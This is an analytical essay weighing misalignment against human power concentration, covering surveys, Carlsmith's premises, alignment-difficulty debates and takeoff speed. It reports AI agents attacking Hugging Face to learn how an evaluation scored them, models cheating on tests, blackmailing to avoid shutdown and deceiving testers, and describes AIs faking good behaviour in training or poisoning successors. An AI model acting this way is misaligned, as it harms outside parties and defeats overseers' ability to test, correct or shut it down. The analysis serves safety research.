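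Grace imagines an AI system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build in that sort of behaviour. She calls systems like this "weak pseudo-agents". If stronger agents tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage will fall on people other than the customer.

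Weak pseudo-agents would raise concerns about human takeover, because they could be capable enough to staff a dictator's army and police without being goal-directed enough to take power from him. If Grace is right about what the market will reward, that is a reason to move effort from misalignment towards power concentration, though she does not draw this conclusion.

Defenders of tools concede part of Gwern's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that when a person must approve every decision, usually either the person approves without really checking or the system loses to a less careful rival. They rely on monitoring and audits instead. Drexler similarly argues that people can guide and monitor AI development from outside its fastest loop. Gwern's limit of 1/s applies only when the process has to wait for the human, so the remaining disagreement is whether looser supervision is enough.

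Narayanan and Kapoor also offer evidence that competition can reward caution. In the self-driving car industry, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than crashes are to a car.

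More importantly, they leave out military AI. Armed forces face some of the strongest pressure to remove humans, and Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones. An army is also where someone planning a coup would most want machines that obey. Car companies' experience is weak evidence about either incentive.

Other writers doubt that developers can simply choose to build tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, describes another way a tool could become an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most powerful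 of them, so the best plan may be to let it act. Following that plan would turn the tool into an agent, even though its developers built it only to advise.

Because of this danger, Bengio and colleagues want to set the Scientist AI's training objective independently of anything it does in the world. If its actions can't improve its score, training shouldn't reward it for acting. But their paper is a research plan, and it doesn't show that a system built this way would stay passive once it was far more capable than people.

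### Field's survey

There is some evidence that people who work on AI safety differ from other AI experts on these questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He got 111 replies, about ten of them from safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

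Field found two clusters of belief. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Each cluster includes both beliefs about what AI is like and an opinion about the danger, so the clusters can't show that the beliefs produced the opinion.

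The average answers to three of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |

The gap between safety researchers and academics is about three times as large on the off switch as on the statement about tools. Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined to expect AI to have goals, but they were far more pessimistic about stopping it.

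Only seven of the ten safety researchers seem to have rated these statements, because every average for the group is a whole number of sevenths (2.57 is 18/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), which ten people's answers could not produce. Given how much answers varied across the whole sample, an average of seven answers is uncertain by about 0.4 points for the statement about tools and 0.5 for the one about the off switch. The gap on tools could easily be due to chance, but the gap on the off switch probably isn't.

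Most of these safety researchers also came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and may have picked up their views from the same teachers and reading. Respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, were less likely to think AI could always be turned off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

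Field tried to change participants' minds. He randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings and then asked for their ratings again. Three readings were warnings about AI or other technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A single short text is a weak test of whether beliefs can change, and an even weaker test of whether priorities would change with them.

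The survey compares safety researchers with other experts. It doesn't compare safety researchers who put misalignment first with those who put power concentration first, and none of its nine statements mentions human takeover. The largest gap in the table, on the off switch, may be the least useful for explaining disagreement inside the field. The seven safety researchers' answers averaged 1.29, so at least five were "strongly disagree" and none were "agree". If safety researchers in general are that close to unanimous, that question can't be what divides them. They could still be divided over whether AI will have goals, where their average was between "disagree" and "neutral".

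One respondent, asked about misconceptions, said the most pressing risk was unethical corporations using AI, not evil AI destroying humanity. Field doesn't report whether this person was a safety researcher or thought AI would remain a tool.

### What the agents of 2026 settle

By 2026, companies were building AI that acts for long stretches without a person prompting each step. The claim that AI acts only when asked is therefore false, and Gwern was right that there would be demand for agents. Drexler's view fits this better than the simplest version of the tool view does, because he always counted agents among the products. But these agents don't necessarily have lasting goals of their own.

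In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation scored them.

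One reading is that people had specified the task badly. The agents were trying to get a good score, as their developers intended, and neither their instructions nor their training effectively ruled out this way of getting one. If so, the goal came from the task and would end with it. The other reading is that training had given the agents a goal that nobody chose, such as finding out how people judge them, and that they would pursue it in other tasks too. METR's finding about the motive is consistent with both readings.

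Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that an evaluation revealed the behaviour before anyone gave these agents important responsibilities, which is how their filter should work. But the filter is supposed to limit the harm from failures, and this failure harmed a company outside the test.

The incident also shows a gap in the claim that people can always switch AI off, because they first have to know that they need to. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

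Developers could help decide between the two readings by giving similar agents the same task with explicit limits, or tasks with no score, and checking whether the agents still tried to find out how people judged them. If the agents stopped, bad specification would be the better explanation, unless they had recognised the experiment and were behaving well only while it lasted. The result should affect how researchers rank the risks, because an agent that oversteps only when its instructions are badly specified could still serve a dictator who specified them well, while an agent with a persistent goal of its own would threaten the dictator too.

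## How hard alignment is expected to be

Beliefs about alignment difficulty affect the ranking more directly than most others, because greater difficulty moves the two risks in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI takeover if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before they know how to align or control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that today's methods would lead to disaster no matter who used them. If they are right, a dictator who built superintelligence would lose control of it just as an elected government would, and keeping it from the dictator would achieve little unless everyone else also refrained from building it.

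If developers can easily train AI to do what they want, an AI takeover is unlikely, and the main danger comes from the people giving the AI orders.

The ranking model can express this with a small change. Assume that highly capable AI agents arrive, and let a be the chance that developers can make them obey. If developers can't, AI takes over with chance f. If they can, a person or group takes over with chance p. Then

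Ratio = [(1 − a)·f / (a·p)] × (L_M / L_H) × (t_M / t_H)

Raising a from 20% to 80% cuts (1 − a)/a from 4 to 1/4, so the case for putting misalignment first becomes 16 times weaker. This assumes that nothing else changes and that obedience is available either to everyone or to no one.

### When alignment is possible but costly

A safe way of building AI may exist but require more money or time than a risky one, or result in worse performance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that people sometimes call these drawbacks an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, they put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

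Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If aligning its new system takes one month, the company can do the work and keep a two-month lead. Its executives then control obedient AI that nobody else can match, which makes a human takeover easier. If alignment takes six months, the company must either give up its lead or skip some of the work, and skipping work makes an AI takeover more likely. A researcher who doesn't know how long alignment will take has reason to worry about both kinds of takeover.

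Two people could agree on how much research alignment needs and still rank the risks differently, if they disagree about whether it can be finished in time. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expected alignment to be too hard to finish between the day one team gets a sufficiently capable AGI and the day somebody deploys one, though he did not expect it to be harder than anything people had ever done. He thought that hoping alignment will be easy is like hoping your code has no bugs. Carlsmith replied that he expected years of work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, and increasingly useful help from weaker AI.

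Extra effort may also make the most difference in this middle case. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that heavy investment in safety and political will for international coordination could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In the model's terms, he is claiming that t_M is high.

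If alignment is trivial, developers will manage it without extra help. If it is close to impossible, more research won't solve it, although work on stopping AI development might still be useful. So someone who moves from "nearly impossible" to "hard but solvable" should think an AI takeover less likely, but may have more reason than before to do alignment research.

### Obedience and good values

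An AI system aligned to its operator will help with a coup if the operator wants one, while a system with good values would refuse. Both count as aligned if their developers and users intended the behaviour, but only the second gives any protection against human takeover.

A company can train its AI to refuse such requests from customers, but that does little to protect anyone from the company itself, because whoever controls the training can train the refusal away. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple interventions are very effective at making current models behave better. He acknowledges that it is also easy to push a model the other way, and that an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude, just as smart and agentic, would be "pretty easy" to make. Anyone persuaded by his optimism about alignment therefore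 has a reason to worry more about who controls the training.

Giving an AI good values also carries a risk, because an AI that refuses orders it disagrees with may also refuse correction if developers get its values slightly wrong. Developers could aim for an AI that accepts correction and shutdown but won't help anyone seize power. If only plain obedience is easy to train, easy alignment makes human takeover more likely. If this combination is easy to train too, the danger of takeover depends on whether developers choose to train it and whether outsiders can check that they did.

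### Carlsmith's six premises

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith considered what he called "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

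He then broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
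| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The third premise concerns alignment difficulty. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will meet, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe. To deceive its developers, it would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment, and go undetected by people looking for deception.

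He also had reasons for pessimism. Machine learning selects systems for measurable behaviour but doesn't give people direct control over the systems' objectives. Even without deception, a company might knowingly deploy a risky system because its rivals would.

The fourth and fifth premises depend more on how people respond. Carlsmith compared a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller failures to come first as "warning shots", after which regulators might act and companies might recall products or change their practices. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected less responsible developers to use APS systems anyway.

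In the ranking model, the first premise corresponds roughly to c, the second to g, the next three to m, and the last to the size of L_M. Multiplying the second to fifth premises gives about 8%, which is Carlsmith's implied chance of an AI takeover once such systems are possible. This figure is more useful for ranking the two risks than the headline 5%, because c cancels out of the comparison.

Carlsmith did not consider any of these numbers precise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The total ranged from about 1% when he combined his lowest plausible figures to about 40% when he combined his highest. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He excluded scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and he did not compare work on misalignment with work on other problems.

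### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy also collected outside reviews, which Carlsmith (2021) published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and added to until 2023. That year, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, how likely the same premises were. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median estimates. The estimates below date from 2021 to 2023, and many of the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

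| Forecaster | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Lost power | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
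| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
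| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The table leaves out an anonymous reviewer, a computer scientist, who gave no figure for alignment difficulty but put the total probability below 0.001%. The reviewer objected that Carlsmith's framing ignored correlations between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment, and suggested that human misuse might provide the warning shots.

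Reviewers who thought alignment was harder generally gave higher totals. Among the eleven individual reviewers in the table, the rank correlation between the third premise and the stated total is about 0.8. But the correlation is about the same for the fifth premise, and some correlation is inevitable because each premise is a factor in the total.

There are also exceptions. The anonymous engineer gave the third premise a higher probability than Kokotajlo did, but a total of only 2%, because the engineer expected warning shots to prevent most large failures. Aschenbrenner gave the second, third and fourth premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith, yet his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. All of that difference comes from his later timelines, his greater confidence that people would correct failures, and his milder view of the outcome.

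None of these people had to say which risk they put first, but Lifland came closest to comparing the risks' sizes. He gave 30% to catastrophes that satisfied all six premises and 35–40% to AI-related existential catastrophes of every kind. The extra 5 to 10 points include both human takeover and any misalignment cases that the premises miss, so he evidently thought misalignment was a much larger risk than human takeover.

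### Splitting up a disagreement

Because each total is a product, the ratio between two people's totals is the product of their ratios on the individual premises. The logarithms of those ratios add up, so we can calculate how much each premise contributes to the gap. For example, Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's, and their figures for alignment difficulty differ by a factor of five. Alignment difficulty therefore accounts for about 37% of the gap on a log scale (log 5 / log 74).

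| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 18% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 37% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 5. Lost power | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 5% |
| All six | 30% | 0.4% | 74 | 100% |

Alignment difficulty is the largest source of disagreement between them. Together with the fourth premise, on whether misaligned systems would do great damage by seeking power, it accounts for about half the gap.

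Their difference on the first premise doesn't affect the ranking. Once APS systems are possible, multiplying the probabilities of only the second to fifth premises gives a 49% chance of AI takeover for Lifland and 1.8% for Garfinkel, or odds of about 0.95 and 0.018. If the two agreed about everything else in the model, Lifland's reason for favouring misalignment over human takeover would be about 50 times as strong as Garfinkel's.

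The same method gives a very different result for Carlsmith and the superforecasters. They gave a higher probability that alignment would be hard, 58% against his 40%, yet multiplying their medians gives a total about 1/25 of his. The fifth premise accounts for 65% of this gap, the fourth for 30%, and the sixth, which partly concerns how good the AI's values would be, for 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the superforecasters' answers to the first three premises narrow the gap.

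Alignment difficulty was therefore not a crux for the typical superforecaster. Raising their probability that alignment is hard from 58% to 100% would have less than doubled their total risk estimate. The estimate was low because they expected that power-seeking AI would rarely do enormous damage and would almost never end up in charge. To change their minds, an alignment researcher would have needed evidence about how failures escalate.

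Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters after seeing their answers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Whether multiplying premises makes the total too low

Soares objected that Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises tends to produce small numbers whatever the subject. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each premise about 50%, six premises yield about 1.5% and three yield 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

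Soares also thought people update too little as they go through the premises. If the first few turn out to be true, whoever predicted them probably understood something about the situation, so the later ones should become much more likely. He suspected he had made this mistake himself, because his six figures multiply to 69% while his three-premise version gave 77%.

He showed how the method can also produce pessimism. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument into the steps it actually has, since some arguments really do need many separate things to be true. One example is a prediction that someone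 will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack.

Lifland made a related objection about the goal, comparing the problem to a board game in which players often aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For AI, that would be a state in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that takes over. Reaching that state means dealing with every developer who could build such a system, which people can easily forget when they imagine a single system going wrong. Carlsmith answered that focusing on reaching a good future would bring in too many other problems, including people misusing aligned AI.

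Several forecasters' answers fit Soares's suspicion. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. Garfinkel's figures implied 0.4%, but he said he would have guessed a couple of percent before seeing that result. The superforecasters gave a total of 1%, while their medians multiply to 0.2%, although the product of a group's medians needn't equal its median total. If Garfinkel's true view was 2%, the gap between him and Lifland was closer to 15-fold than 74-fold.

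The problem could distort a ranking of risks as well as a single estimate. A researcher might divide AI takeover into six steps and human takeover into two, assign each step a probability of about 50%, and conclude that human takeover is 16 times as likely. A fair comparison requires breaking down both scenarios at the same level of detail.

### Whether alignment looks solvable now

Two Anthropic researchers who both call alignment unsolved have recently disagreed about how hard it will be. Leike thinks it increasingly looks solvable. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that today's models are mostly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

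Leike's optimism comes from what happened as companies expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. He had feared that it would make models agentic and deceptive. Some evidence from early 2025 supported this fear, as one Claude model often cheated on programming tests and most of the new models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He grew nervous enough to write an internal memo.

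Later models did better in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was better aligned by this measure than Sonnet 4.5, from September, which was much better aligned than the models from May. Leike says that fairly simple additions to the training data reduced "agentic misalignment", such as the blackmail, to essentially zero.

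Leike concludes that the models' awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the improvement, though he can't speak for other companies' models. When Anthropic removed some training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became less misaligned as well as less aware. The improvement is good evidence that developers can fix problems they can see, but much weaker evidence about problems that people can't detect. Leike accepts that supervising AI whose actions people don't understand is still an unsolved problem.

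Hubinger emphasises this limit. Using a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, he says alignment could be about as hard as building the steam engine, or as hard as the Apollo programme. Fixing visible bad behaviour would be enough in the steam-engine case. He thinks researchers have little evidence against the Apollo case because they have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what current models do, and the misaligned ones have been visibly misaligned.

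At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave separate probabilities for three ways in which training could cause catastrophic misalignment:

| Source of misalignment | Probability in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned "persona", or character, that the model can imitate | 10–15% | Researchers have met only the easy version |
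| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with goals of its own | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and mostly untested |

The last of these begins with the expectation that companies will want AI that can, for example, run a business for years. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with that job, so training rewards a system for pursuing them. With enough such training, the system may become an agent with long-term goals. It would then have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals, and training would no longer correct them because the behaviour already looks good.

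If Hubinger is right about this route, the improvement in 2025 is less reassuring than it seems, because developers had done little training of this kind. He does respond to evidence, since he lowered the first probability when larger models did not show the problem.

AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so visible misbehaviour has not disappeared across the industry. A year earlier, early versions of Claude Opus 4 had shown record rates of deception in Anthropic's tests, and Leike reports that the company corrected most of this before release. An optimist like Leike can point out that testing exposed the deception in time to reduce it. A pessimist can reply that the company did not correct all of it, and that the agents in 2026 harmed a company outside the test.

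Both readings are reasonable, but people noticed these failures, and Hubinger worries mainly about ones they would miss. The failures are still evidence that companies don't already know how to make capable agents obey, which weakens any case for putting power concentration first that assumes they do.

Leike plans to hand the hard part of alignment to AI. He argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as a human at alignment work and trustworthy enough to do the rest, rather than align superintelligence directly. People could still check its work, because they do alignment research themselves. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts.

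A commenter on Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, with no independent group to catch it. Research also requires judgment calls at every stage, even in choosing which results to plot, so people can't check just the difficult parts.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doesn't want people to wait for it. He argues that the automated researcher must itself be aligned, that human researchers need to understand the hard problems well enough to judge its work, and that a race between companies may leave it too little time. If he is right, people have a reason to start on alignment now even if AI will eventually do most of the work. If AI could soon do that work without them, new recruits would add less, and some might do more good by working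 on power concentration instead.

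## How fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it

If AI can take over alignment research, it can also take over the research that makes AI more capable, and progress might then speed up greatly. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is easy to confuse with *timelines*, which are about when AGI will arrive.

In a late but sudden takeoff, AGI might arrive in 2055 and AI might outperform all the world's scientists combined six months later. Researchers would have decades to prepare but almost no time to react. If AGI instead arrived in 2029 and AI took another 20 years to outperform the world's scientists, the takeoff would be early but gradual. Researchers would have little time to prepare for AGI, but they would have two decades to learn from its failures before anything far more capable existed.

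### When AI research speeds itself up

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the code, data and training methods that get more out of the same chips. New chips can take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost immediately.

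AI could do the work of millions of researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day. In one benchmark, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

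A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but each improvement has been harder to find than the last. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered whether the feedback or the growing difficulty would have the larger effect once AI did all the research. Progress accelerates if software performance doubles more than once for each doubling of total research input. Economists write this number of performance doublings as r.

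Suppose that doubling software performance lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next doubling requires about 1.4 times as much research as the first, which twice as many researchers finish in about 4.2 months. If r is 0.5, it requires four times as much research, which takes them a year.

| Doubling of software performance | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
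|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
| All five | 17 months | 30 months | 15.5 years |

If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. Physical limits rule this out, so r must eventually fall below one, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

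Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, which have central figures ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the areas extend below one. Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of the central figures that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

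These estimates of r could be too high because they come from a period when companies were also adding computing power very quickly. Some software improvements help only in very large training runs, so some of the past gains attributed to software may also have required more chips. The estimates could also be too low, since most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

A shortage of computing power could also hold back the research, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to, because researchers can sometimes predict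 from very small tests how a method will work at large scale.

Training some models also currently takes three months or more. If a year's worth of progress at today's pace took only five weeks, a three-month training run would span about two and a half years' worth of progress. Companies would have to shorten their training runs or find ways to keep improving a model without retraining it.

### Why a fast takeoff seems to favour misalignment work

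The usual argument is that in a slow takeoff, what Carlsmith calls "warning shots" would come before any system could take over. In a fast takeoff, AI might need only a few months to go from too weak to do lasting damage to too strong to stop, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

People would also have fewer chances to correct mistakes. If AI does the research, human researchers see less of it and may lose the expertise to recognise a problem. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In a fast takeoff, several generations might inherit a hidden goal before anyone finished investigating the first generation.

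The first system to take off might also be so far ahead that nothing else could stop it. If many systems had similar abilities, people could use some of them to resist one that went wrong. All these considerations increase m, the chance that agentic AI takes over.

Yudkowsky has long defended a view like this, and in late 2021 he debated it with Christiano in a series of published conversations. Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps, and thought AI might not transform the economy until shortly before it became powerful enough to destroy the world. Christiano expected somewhat weaker systems to come first and to change the economy greatly. In a 2018 essay, he had proposed testing this by whether world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast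 by historical standards.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find short-term predictions on which they disagreed. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, and a sudden advance in competition mathematics is very different from a sudden takeover.

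Both men considered misalignment a leading danger, though they disagreed about takeoff. Neither scenario in Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" requires one system to leap ahead of the rest. His belief in a slow takeoff affected which kinds of misalignment worried him.

Most respondents to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues had likewise become less confident in the sudden "Superintelligence" scenario, but as a group they still considered misaligned AI a leading danger. None of the surveys described so far compares researchers' priorities with their views on takeoff speed, so there is no direct evidence that the two are correlated.

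### A fast takeoff also gives someone a large lead

A fast takeoff makes both AI takeover and human takeover more likely, but the argument for putting misalignment first includes only the effect on AI takeover. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the first company to automate AI research will get a big boost in speed, so a small lead over its rivals could quickly become very large. He thinks there could be a year in which only one project matters.

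The figures Chan and colleagues use give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. Software performance currently doubles about every four and a half months, so at first the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. By the time the leader's progress has sped up tenfold, its software is about 11 times as good, though the rival is still three months behind.

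Others would struggle to restrain a company or state with such a lead. Chan and colleagues argue that rival states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Automation would also replace many of the employees who might notice or resist if the company's own leaders tried to exploit the lead.

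Suppose a researcher comes to expect a fast takeoff. She is sure that AI will be agentic, so g is 1. She raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 30%, and h, the chance of a human takeover if AI doesn't take over, from 5% to 20%. The odds of an AI takeover rise by a factor of 3.9 and h by a factor of 4. She should be much more worried about both risks, but her ranking of them should stay almost the same unless the losses or the value of extra work also changed.

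A fast takeoff might even be a reason to focus more on power concentration and less on misalignment. In a slow takeoff, several companies might have AI of similar ability. If an executive at one company made its AI secretly loyal to him, the other companies' AI would probably not share that loyalty and could help to stop him. Davidson argues that misalignment is different because if one company fails to align its AI, the others have probably failed too. The misaligned systems might then work together to take power.

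If Davidson is right, competition between companies protects more against human takeover than against AI takeover, so a fast takeoff that ended the competition would weaken protection against human takeover more. The argument isn't decisive. Davidson accepted his interviewer's point that a misaligned AI could make a deal with one secretly loyal to a person. And a fast takeoff could still raise the chance of AI takeover more than that of human takeover for other reasons, such as the lack of warnings.

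Davidson helped develop the case for a fast takeoff, but he works mainly on human takeover rather than misalignment. He says he became relatively more interested in human takeover because he is optimistic about alignment. He thinks AI will most likely be easy to align, with small hiccups along the way. His view of alignment difficulty seems to explain his priorities better than his view of takeoff does.

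### What could go wrong in a slow takeoff

A gradual takeoff would give people more time to fix misaligned AI and to stop anyone gaining a decisive lead, but people could still lose control of their future. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could cause "gradual disempowerment" as it replaced people in the economy, politics and culture. This could happen even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its operator wanted.

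Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, explained the argument to Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. Once AI can do the work and the fighting more cheaply, a state that protects its citizens' freedoms may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Voters might keep electing politicians who promise to put humans first, but whichever party won would face the same competition.

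Duvenaud also expects governments to become less tolerant of protest. Today most people have jobs and can't spend all day blocking roads, and the economy needs them to move around freely. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, a state that allowed protest as freely as states do now would collapse.

Wiblin objected that people would own the AI and so receive the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. He expects people to live very well at first, possibly for a long time. He thinks the danger comes once the machine economy has grown enough to make land or energy scarce. A family's acre could then support perhaps millions of AI minds instead, and people who neither produced anything nor understood the economy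 might not be able to keep their property. He admits he has no decisive argument that they would lose it.

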